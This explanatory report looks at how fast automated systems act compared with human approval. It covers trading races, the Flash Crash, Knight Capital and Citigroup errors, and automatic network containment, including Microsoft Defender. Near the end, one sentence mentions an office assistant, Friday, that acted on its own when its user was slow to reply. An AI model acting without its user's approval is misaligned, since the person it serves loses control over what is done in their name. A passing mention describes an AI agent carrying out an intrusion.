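The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up only 0.043 seconds of the day in a typical FTSE 100 stock, but about 22% of trading volume took place in them. About 4% of the time, the first message to reach the exchange lost the race because of small random delays inside the exchange's system.

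Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses. This fits the model, in which the fastest firms take turns winning and slower ones have almost no chance. Snipers won about 90% of races, and in the rest the stale quote was cancelled first. The top six did about 80% of the trading against stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, so on balance they took money from slower firms.

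The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth had lost money one second later. Total race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races, which is around 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%. They had no race-free market to compare, so they reached this estimate by applying the model to London's data.

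To estimate the worldwide figure, they first checked how race profits varied from day to day. Trading volume alone explained 81% of the variation, and profits rose roughly in proportion to it. They then multiplied the value of shares traded on the world's exchanges in 2018 by the 0.42 basis points, which gave $4.8 billion a year. The total is $2.3 billion if only messages within 50 microseconds of each other count as a race, and $8.4 billion if the window is 3 milliseconds.

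That range reflects uncertainty about what counts as a race, but not about the larger assumption that the rest of the world resembles London in 2015. US shares trade on many more exchanges, which creates more chances for a quote to go stale, so the American rate could well be higher. The total also leaves out futures, currencies and government bonds, so the figure of about $5 billion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for shares alone.

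### Does fast trading help anyone else?

Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading has made markets much cheaper to use, and Hendershott and colleagues likewise found that algorithms narrowed spreads on large NYSE stocks. But most of the fall in costs came by the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds, so it is little evidence of how valuable the latest gains in speed are.

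More direct evidence that speed can help comes from the Stockholm exchange, which offered traders a faster connection. Most of the buyers were firms that post prices for others to trade against. Brogaard, Hagströmer, Nordén and Riordan, in *Trading Fast and Slow* (2015), found that these firms used the faster connection to avoid being sniped, and that trading became cheaper even for those who had not bought it. A firm that can cancel a stale quote sooner doesn't need as wide a spread to cover its losses.

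Rain disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York, temporarily removing the fastest firms' advantage. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) found that trading costs fell during these disruptions. This is compatible with the Stockholm result if the effect of speed depends on who gets it. In Stockholm, the extra speed went mainly to firms protecting their quotes, while a link that only a few firms can use also helps them snipe everyone else.

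Fast traders may also make prices more accurate. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) found that high-frequency firms tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. This is a real benefit, but its size depends on how much earlier the correction comes. It is hard to see what an investor or a company gains from a price that is right a few microseconds sooner, when companies publish their earnings once a quarter.

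Speed can also help by increasing competition among snipers. In the theoretical model in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2021), faster trading brings more of them into the same auction, which narrows the spread. This benefit depends on the market running auctions, which most continuous markets do only at certain times of day.

### Auctions every tenth of a second

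Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. These would work like the NYSE's closing auction, with one price for all orders, but would run perhaps every tenth of a second.

This reduces the reward for speed in two ways. First, if one firm reacts 100 microseconds faster than another, the difference matters only when news arrives in a 100-microsecond window near the end of the interval, which happens 0.1% of the time, whereas in a continuous market it matters every time. Second, if several fast firms spot a stale offer in that window, it goes to the highest bidder. Their bids push the price up towards the new value, so the owner of the stale offer loses little or nothing.

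Taiwan's stock exchange moved the opposite way on 23 March 2020, replacing auctions held every few seconds with continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (2020), found that trading costs and losses to better-informed or faster traders rose after the switch, as the model predicts. But the pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere that month, which makes it harder to tell how much of the rise came from the switch.

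Few exchanges have moved toward what Budish recommends. Cboe's European exchange has run auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second since 2015, but it also offers continuous trading, where firms can still snipe. In 2023 Budish acknowledged that the private sector had not fixed the problem and might need a push from regulators.

His work with Robin Lee and John Shim offers an explanation. US stock exchanges earn more than $1 billion a year by selling fast connections and data, but charge only about a hundredth of a cent per share for trading. In their model, the first exchange to adopt batch auctions would attract business, but its rivals could copy it, and then none of them would have speed to sell. Every exchange may therefore prefer to keep the current design, even though a better one would probably succeed.

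### Slowing orders down

The US exchange IEX has instead added a delay, passing incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that holds them up by 350 microseconds. The delay changes the order of arrival because it does not apply equally to the exchange's own software, which tracks prices on other markets and can update quotes while the snipers' orders are still in the coil.

Depending on its design, a delay can protect one group of fast traders at the expense of everyone else. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha started holding up orders that traded against existing quotes, while letting some firms update their quotes without delay. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), found that firms posting prices on Alpha did better, but those on other exchanges had more losses and trading costs rose across the market. The delay gave firms on Alpha time to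 see trades elsewhere and withdraw their quotes before the rest of a large order reached them.

Citadel Securities, one of the largest high-speed trading firms, made a similar complaint when IEX planned to bring its delay to options trading. The SEC approved the new exchange, IEX Options, in September 2025, and Citadel challenged the approval in court. Its lawyer argued that the design favoured one sophisticated group of traders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). Citadel also disputed that latency arbitrage exists in options markets.

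The appeals court rejected all of Citadel's arguments in May 2026. Its opinion, as quoted in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel’s Petition Against IEX Options* (2026), opens by describing 350 microseconds as a long time for a high-frequency trader. The ruling cleared IEX Options to launch later in the year, and in October the clearing house OCC (2026) announced that it would settle the new exchange's trades.

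Speed is still a selling point, however. Options Xchange Group (2026), which hopes to open two US options exchanges, is advertising "deterministic, low-latency execution" on one of them, planned for late 2027. The other would divide trades among the firms quoting the best price, usually in proportion to the size of their quotes, instead of favouring whoever posted first. Being first in the queue would therefore be less valuable, although a firm could still profit by being the first to trade against a stale quote.

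IEX's delay and a tenth-of-a-second auction are both too short for a person to read a price and decide what to do, so neither would bring back human approval. An exchange that wanted people to approve each order would need intervals of many seconds or minutes, and investors would have to wait that long to trade. Budish lists the benefits and drawbacks of much longer intervals as an open research question.

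### What people still decide

No person approves the individual orders in a race. If the winning margin is 10 microseconds, a one-second check takes 100,000 times as long as that margin.

People at these firms make their decisions before the software trades. They choose which signals it should respond to, such as a jump in American futures that might justify repricing a British stock, and test those choices on old data. They decide which exchanges to trade on and which faster links are worth buying. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that skilled staff may be the most important investment in the race. People also limit how much the software may buy or lose, and decide whether to switch it back on after something goes wrong.

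Most of these decisions can take days without the firm losing a race. The exception is how many checks the software should run before sending an order, because each check adds latency. Budish, citing the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, notes that trading algorithms have to give up some error-checking to gain speed. The race therefore puts pressure on automatic safeguards, in addition to ruling out human ones.

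## The 2010 Flash Crash and Knight Capital's 45-minute loss

Trading software can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. In August 2012, old code on one server cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $460 million. Nobody had to approve the individual orders in either case. At Citigroup in London in 2022, a trader did have to approve the order, but clicked past hundreds of warnings and started a sale thousands of times larger than intended.

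### How the market fell and recovered

The SEC investigated the Flash Crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the agencies' joint report at length. The agencies traced the fall to one large order. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the order was filled.

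Someone at the company had chosen those settings, but nobody had to decide whether to continue as the price fell. According to the joint report, the company had earlier sold the same number of contracts by combining manual trading with programs that adjusted for price and time. That sale took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

Tying a program's selling pace to trading volume can also create a feedback loop. If fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises and the program sells faster, even though no new buyers want to hold the contracts.

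High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought at first, but these firms hold small positions for short periods. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every trade in the contract, found that the intermediaries' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The program sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, so at its average pace it would have used up that capacity in a little over two minutes. Other traders bought futures and sold the matching fund or the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

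By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The Chicago exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, as it does when a chain of *stop orders*, which trigger once the price reaches a set level, would move the price too far. Traders could submit, change or cancel orders during the pause, but nothing traded until an auction set a new starting price. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the futures reopened slightly higher and rose by more than 40 points, almost 4%, in the next three minutes.

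Many individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors' stop orders. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

Five seconds is long enough to interrupt a chain of automatic sales and for other programs to submit buy orders, but too short for a person to find out why a market is falling. The pause is therefore better evidence for automatic halts than for human judgement, though a single crash can't show how prices would have moved without it.

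### What caused the crash

Many people suspected high-frequency traders of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues identified the 16 most active intermediary accounts and compared their trading second by second with price changes, on the day of the crash and the three days before. The relationship did not change significantly while prices fell. Slower market makers did change their behaviour, and some did not trade at all that day.

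This suggests that the fastest firms did not start the crash, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. Shortly before the pause, as the price fell further, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. The data include only completed trades, so they can't show whether fast firms withdrew buy orders. The study is also not fully independent of the official account, because the joint report drew on an early version of the study.

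The exchange's early review found no evidence of improper trading. Five years after the crash, in *Release Number 7156-15* (2015), the CFTC accused the trader Navinder Singh Sarao of *spoofing*, or misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders he intended to cancel. It alleged that his program put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the futures price for more than two hours before the drop. In a settlement described in *Release Number 7486-16* (2016), Sarao admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders and had to pay more than $38 million.

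In another paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer suggestive evidence of a further cause. Traders who normally keep futures and share prices in line may have stopped doing so, leaving the large seller dependent on buyers in one market. Menkveld and Yueshen also found that half the orders from the mutual fund's program were market orders, which sell at the prices buyers are already offering. This answers an objection from the data company Nanex, which argued that the program never sold at those prices.

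A large automatic sale, an already unsettled market and misleading orders could all have contributed to the crash. According to the joint report, the program kept selling while prices were recovering, so its selling alone was not enough to keep them down. None of these explanations requires a program to have malfunctioned. The mutual fund's program apparently ran as configured, so a test for software errors would not have caught the problem.

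### Old code on one server

Knight's trading software malfunctioned. The firm, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had changed the software to take part in a new NYSE program for small investors' orders. The SEC approved the program in July 2012, and it was due to begin on 1 August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the malfunction in detail.

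The change affected SMARS, Knight's system for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to exchanges. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares traded and stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg were switched on after that, it would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

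The new software reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg so that the setting would start the new function instead. From 27 July, Knight installed the software on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

A *staged rollout*, which installs a change on a few machines first, can expose a fault before it spreads. Knight Capital's could not, because the NYSE program had not started, so the servers were not yet receiving the orders that would trigger the fault.

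The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. By the time the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff had enough time to act, because the first email came almost an hour and a half before the losses began.

After the opening, seven servers handled orders correctly while the eighth kept sending new ones. SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares, or almost 1.9 million per customer order. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not send that information to SMARS.

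Knight's senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened. Their monitoring tool had no automatic alerts, did not display the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares appeared in an account that held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technology team tried to find the problem while SMARS continued trading.

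The team made the problem worse when it tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a software fault, but the new software had kept the old Power Peg function switched off on those servers, so they began running it too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the trading.

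### What a faster stop would have saved

Knight Capital's $460 million loss over 45 minutes averaged about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

Knight did not lose money at a constant rate. Its failed fix spread the fault to more servers, so it may have lost less in the first five minutes than the average rate implies, in which case stopping early would have saved even more. The loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could later close its positions.

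An automatic limit could have taken effect much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. Even if the early pace was only a tenth of that, the account would have passed its limit in less than ten seconds.

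People could not realistically have approved every trade, since approving 4 million at one second each would take 46 days without a break. The SEC pointed to simpler checks, such as comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, or having a second technician confirm that all eight servers had the new software.

Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a disaster test to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send large numbers of mistaken orders.

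### A trader who approved the mistake

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a list of sales worth $444 billion, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader checked the total in only one field, and that field was wrong. A data feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

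A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large UK financial firms, adds that 65 of the warnings were *hard blocks*, limits no trader could override. The trader overrode the rest with one click. The warning about the total value, at the bottom of the list, was only that the system could not calculate it. A final confirmation box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

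The software had prompted for human approval twice and received it both times. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the sale, and a later system rejected another $7 billion. Once trading began, other automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes. An index of European shares excluding the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start.

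Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute, roughly a third of Knight's rate. The bank's algorithm helped contain the damage because it was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day. The mutual fund's program in 2010, by contrast, sold faster whenever other traders did.

The people responsible for monitoring did not stop the sale. One team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts in about six seconds but escalated none of them. Its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software hid all but eight of the alerts the team should have seen, and the team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

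The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded another trade correctly, and managed to cancel the sale at 9:10:30 after several attempts. The first person to stop the sale was therefore the same trader who had not caught the error at the approval step.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of such sales since 2013. The FCA concluded that a similar block in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added a $4 billion block there eleven days after the incident. It also tightened a control that stopped trading in a share after its price moved by a set percentage. Staff had loosened that limit from 5% to 15% during the March 2020 market turmoil, and nobody had reviewed it since.

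The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. The PRA said it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, and that Citigroup's own auditors had also found weaknesses. The firm had corrected most of the problems by May 2022, but did not expect to fix the rest until the end of 2025.

### What regulators put back

Regulators responded to the earlier failures with several kinds of automatic limits. In Europe, they also required a *kill switch*, a control that immediately stops an automatic system.

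| Safeguard | What it stops | How fast it acts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Orders that are too large, badly priced, repeated or beyond a firm's financial limits | Before the order reaches the market | Software, using limits the firm sets in advance |
| Price bands for single stocks | Trades too far from the recent average price | Immediately, with a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds | Exchanges' software, under fixed rules |
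| Market-wide circuit breakers | All US share trading after a large fall in the S&P 500 | Once the index reaches a set limit | Fixed rules |
| Kill switch | A firm's orders that have not yet traded | Once someone or something activates it | Usually the firm's staff |

The SEC's *Market Access Rule*, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have automatic controls against mistaken orders and orders that exceed financial limits. Because all such brokers must run these checks, doing so puts a firm at less of a disadvantage in a latency race.

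Such a rule still depends on how firms apply it. By August 2012, Knight had been subject to the rule for a year. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

Price bands, which US exchanges introduced in 2013, would have blocked the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash. They normally prevent trades more than 5% away from a large company's average price over the previous five minutes, or 10% for most other shares. They would have been less useful in limiting Knight's loss. If a price rises gradually, the average rises with it, so the trades can stay inside the band. The bands also place no limit on how many shares one firm buys.

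Market-wide circuit breakers existed in 2010, but their first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which the Flash Crash did not quite reach. The current rules compare the S&P 500 with its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The 7% limit stopped trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. On the first three days, the market closed below the level that triggered the halt, and on the 16th it ended 12% down. A 15-minute halt gives investors time to read the news and reconsider their orders, but it won't reverse a fall that has a real economic cause. It is also hard to judge how much worse those days would have been without the halts.

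Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. The time needed to stop an algorithm also includes the time taken to notice a problem. Citigroup's trader took more than ten minutes to notice that something was wrong, then about three and a half minutes to cancel the sale. A kill switch also can't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned any shares it had bought before using one.

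### Limits and human decisions

Most of these safeguards limit losses without returning individual trading decisions to people. Staff choose the limits in advance, and software applies them. Even after a 15-minute market-wide halt, trading restarts on a schedule rather than when a person decides it is safe.

The European rules require a trading system to switch itself off after an algorithm has repeated its strategy a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This approval gate could have stopped a fault like Knight's without requiring anyone to approve 4 million trades.

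Similarly, orders that Citigroup's software suspended stayed out of the market until staff released them. On 2 May its controls suspended 242 orders in less than 14 minutes, or about one every three and a half seconds. Staff could not have investigated them properly at that pace, but they did not have to keep up, because suspended orders do not trade.

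## Stopping network intruders before an analyst can respond

A company defending its computer network is racing the intruder. *Containment*, which means cutting a compromised account or computer off from the rest of the network, can stop the intruder from reaching more machines before anyone fully understands the attack. Already in 2003, researchers calculated that containment would have to happen so quickly that a person would have little time to approve it.

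### How much time a worm leaves

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. On 19 July 2001, the Code-Red worm began attacking web servers that ran a popular Microsoft program and infected almost 360,000 of them within 14 hours. Most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw that let it in. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues calculated how fast networks would have to block such a worm to contain it.

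Their model comes from the study of infectious disease. Each infected computer tries internet addresses at random, and any vulnerable computer it reaches becomes infected too. If i is the infected share of vulnerable computers, then

di/dt = βi(1 − i), where β = rN / 2³²

Here r is the number of addresses each infected computer tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable computers, and 2³², about 4.3 billion, is the number of possible addresses. The infection grows exponentially at first and slows once few vulnerable computers are left. With Code-Red's values of 10 addresses a second and 360,000 vulnerable computers, each infected computer initially finds a new victim about every 20 minutes, and the number of infections doubles about every 14 minutes.

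Moore and colleagues varied the defense's reaction time, its blocking method, and the share of networks taking part. Reaction time runs from the infection until the block takes effect, so it includes detecting the worm and warning everyone. To block the worm, a network can *blacklist* infected computers and ignore everything they send, or *filter by content* and discard any message that contains the worm's code.

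If every network takes part and reacts in under 20 minutes, blacklisting holds a worm like Code-Red to 1% of vulnerable computers after 24 hours. An infected computer needs 20 minutes to find a victim, so if it is blocked sooner, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering allows a reaction time of up to two hours, because a single description of the worm stops every copy, while a blacklist needs a new entry for each infected computer. An earlier presentation from the internet research group CAIDA gave limits of under 25 minutes for blocking infected sources and under 3 hours for blocking by content, but these were for holding the worm to 10% of vulnerable computers.

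Faster worms leave much less time to respond. At 100 probes a second, blacklisting must start within 3 minutes to hold infections to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering must start within about 2 minutes.

A fast reaction also can't make up for networks that don't take part. With a two-hour reaction time, Code-Red still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable computers when 75% of customer networks had content filters. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers held it below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers. But against a worm making 100 probes a second, filters at the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted, because the worm spread through the 0.3% of routes between networks that those providers didn't cover.

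Moore and colleagues concluded that containment had to be automatic and start within minutes. During Code-Red, administrators could not routinely intervene in less than a day. But the simulations assume perfect detection, so they measure the harm from delay and leave out the harm from false alarms. Moore and colleagues do warn that a blacklist can cut off healthy computers if the detector is wrong.

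### How fast intruders move now

Many intruders today move through one organisation's network instead of probing the whole internet. Security companies measure their speed by *breakout time*, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to a second. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025, a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the intruder began stealing data within four minutes of entry.

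CrowdStrike sells software that responds to intrusions automatically, so it profits if customers believe that people are too slow. Its average breakout time covers only the criminal intrusions it observed, not those by government spies. It also leaves out intruders who never reached a second computer, since they have no breakout time. The average doesn't show how much the times vary, so a team that responds in 29 minutes can't assume it would stop half of these intruders.

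Mandiant is a Google company that investigates break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes criminal groups that specialise in breaking into networks and then hand their access to a second group, which may install *ransomware*. This software encrypts the victim's files so that the criminals can demand payment. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The second group may still need much longer to do any damage, so the 22 seconds does not measure how long a defender has to respond.

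Other intruders move slowly. The median *dwell time* that Mandiant reported, the time between a break-in and its discovery, rose to 14 days, according to daily.dev's summary of the same report. Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase to spies and insiders who want to stay hidden. If an intruder has gone unnoticed for two weeks, removing a half-hour wait for approval gains little.

An attack can also issue commands quickly but take days to unfold. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, gives one victim's approximate figures for an intrusion carried out by an AI agent. The agent issued about 20,000 commands, far more than an analyst could answer one by one. But four days passed between its first reconnaissance and the full attack, so someone who noticed it on the first day would have had time to think.

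### What Microsoft's software does without asking

Microsoft sells a system called *automatic attack disruption* as part of its Defender security software. According to Microsoft, the system combines warning signs from email, user accounts, computers and online applications into a single incident, identifies which accounts and computers the attacker controls, and contains them.

Combining signals matters because attacks are rare. Suppose a network produces 10 million harmless events and one attack each day, and a detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. The detector raises about 100 false alarms a day. If the software acts only when a second, independent detector with the same error rate flags the same event, false alarms fall to about one every 1,000 days. Real detectors are never fully independent, since an administrator's unusual but legitimate work may set off several at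 once.

Microsoft requires at least 99% confidence, by which it means *precision*, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. Its experts and software judge which detections were correct, using data from customers' networks. Microsoft first runs new detectors in an audit mode, then releases them gradually. Precision does not count missed attacks, so a detector that flags only the most obvious attacks can have very high precision and still miss most intruders.

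If the attacker controls an account, the software can disable it in the company's directory, or leave it active there and have protected computers refuse its connections. If the attacker controls a computer, the software can block communication with it.

In May 2026 Microsoft previewed another automatic action, *isolation*, which cuts a compromised computer off from almost everything except the security service. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that it applies to employees' workstations and ends automatically after a set time. Security staff had been able to isolate computers manually for years, but the new feature does it without a decision from them.

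Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains that a company can exempt particular users, groups of computers or network addresses from containment, though Microsoft advises against it. The same settings let a company require approval before the software cleans up files, but not before containment. According to Microsoft's setup guide, attack disruption runs without manual approval even on computers with a "semi" automatic setting. To stop it on a group of computers, the company has to choose "no automated response", which also switches off automatic investigation there. To opt out entirely, it has to ask Microsoft's support staff.

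People therefore review containments after they happen. The incident page marks each contained account or computer, and staff can release it there. Microsoft tells them to finish investigating first, because releasing a computer too early may let the attacker carry on. Other automation can also undo a containment by accident. For example, a program that regularly checks that every employee's account is active may switch a disabled account back on during an attack.

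### Two minutes at QNET

Microsoft describes a 2026 incident at QNET, a direct-selling company in the QI Group, as an early success for automatic isolation. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker. The rest took just over two minutes:

| Time | Event | Seconds since first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | The malicious code runs, and two detection engines flag it within the same second | 0 |
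| 09:25:02 | The software chooses isolation | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure starts | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The computer is off the network | 128 |

About 80% of this time went into deciding what to do, and the isolation took 12 seconds. Adding a minute for a person to approve it would have raised the total to a little over three minutes, far below CrowdStrike's 29-minute average. Approval that fast would require an analyst who was awake, free and willing to act on very little information. QNET has a small security team and relies on the software for the first five minutes of a serious incident.

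Even the automatic response would have been 101 seconds too late against the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's data. The 128 seconds also exclude any time before the first alert. In Microsoft's timeline, the file was opened between 8:30 and 9:22, but a table in the same account gives about 9:23. If the earlier times are right, the attacker's code may have been on the computer for most of an hour.

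Microsoft saw no malicious activity after the isolation, and Ben Bredenkamp, QI Group's chief information officer, said his team could start work knowing that the situation was under control. But the attacker had not tried to reach a second computer before the isolation, so nobody can tell how much damage an analyst's delay would have caused. Microsoft also chose which incident to publicise.

Containing one account is often not enough when an intruder has several. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* describes an attack on a manufacturer in which the intruder created new accounts with full administrative rights. Security software contained three accounts one after another, but the intruder signed in with a fourth and began encrypting files across the network. The software then contained that account and restricted the server the intruder was using.

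In June 2025 an intruder at a public-sector organisation obtained credentials for the whole network within 24 hours. Microsoft reports that over the following weeks its software repeatedly blocked the accounts the intruder was using, and that the intruder kept switching to others. Partway through, Microsoft turned on a new feature, *predictive shielding*, which restricts important accounts when an attacker has probably stolen their credentials, before the attacker uses those credentials. The attack stopped on 28 July. Acting this early leaves the intruder fewer options, but it also restricts employees' accounts that show no suspicious activity.

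### What a false alarm costs

Cutting off a healthy computer stops someone's work. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, D the extra damage a real attacker would do while the software waited for approval, and C the cost of a wrong containment. Acting immediately is better than waiting when

p × D > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + D)

In an invented example, waiting for an analyst adds $5,000 of damage if an attack is real, and wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500. Isolating the laptop immediately then saves money on average if the chance of a real attack is above 9%. For a server that handles all of the company's orders, where wrongly isolating it costs $500,000, the chance has to be above 99%. Microsoft's standard would be far stricter than necessary for the laptop and only just sufficient for the server. Waiting may also cause more damage on a server, but the example suggests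 why automatic isolation started with workstations.

Some servers are too important to disconnect. *Domain controllers* check who may sign in across a company's network, so disconnecting one can keep employees from working. But Microsoft reports that in more than 78% of attacks directed by a person, intruders breach a domain controller, so exempting these servers from automatic responses would leave a large gap. Microsoft's software selectively restricts a compromised domain controller, aiming to block the attack while still letting employees sign in.

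The actual rate of false alarms is uncertain. In April 2025 Microsoft wrote that Defender disrupts ransomware in three minutes on average, and only when its confidence exceeds 99.99%. If this threshold and the 99% standard both measured precision, the threshold would allow 1 wrong containment in 10,000 and the standard 1 in 100, but they may measure different things. Both figures come from Microsoft, which sells the product, and there appears to be no public, independent measurement of how often Defender contains the wrong account or computer.

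Automatic containment can confuse analysts even when it is correct. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a fraudulent website. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several computers. The analysts did not realise that their own security software had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for signs of a wider attack and called in the organisation's security leaders. Investigating the containment used up some of the time it had saved.

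Marcio Enriquez describes the incident in a SANS Institute paper, *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026), and warns that attackers could turn automatic containment against the organisation it protects. Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that automatic containment helps most where security teams are short of staff, but needs careful tuning. Those teams may also have the least time to tune it. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper and recommended keeping the feature on, with exemptions only where a company has a specific need.

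Removing the approval gate also means that correct containments no longer have to wait for an analyst. Only people whom the software has wrongly cut off have to wait, until someone releases them or the restriction expires. If 99% of containments are correct, only 1% cause such a wait. But its length still depends on the analysts' workload, which is likely to be heaviest during a real attack.

### Why reversible actions come first

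Companies can accept some false alarms in containment because they can limit what each one costs. If an hour offline costs $250 and isolation ends after two hours, a mistake costs about $500 even if nobody notices it. Stolen data, by contrast, can't be taken back. Deleting files or rebuilding a server is harder to undo than blocking network traffic, and usually less urgent once the block is in place. Microsoft's settings let a company require approval for cleaning up files while containment goes ahead.

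The 2003 worm study gave a further reason to start with containment. Software can recognise and block a worm's traffic before anyone understands the flaw the worm exploits, whereas repairing the flaw requires that understanding and usually takes people days. An automatic block gives them that time. The severity of an attack matters as well as the reversibility of the response. Tampere University's *Execute*, a course page on responding to attacks, explains that floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a website are a main target for automatic responses because of their scale and impact.

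A technically reversible action may still do permanent harm. Reconnecting a computer doesn't recover sales lost while it was offline, and staff can't correct a containment they don't know about.

Ending isolation automatically after a time limit protects an employee whom the software has wrongly cut off. But if the attack was real and nobody has investigated by then, a compromised computer goes back onto the network. The office assistant Friday handled delay in the opposite way, acting on its own when its user took too long to reply.

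## The July 2024 CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers

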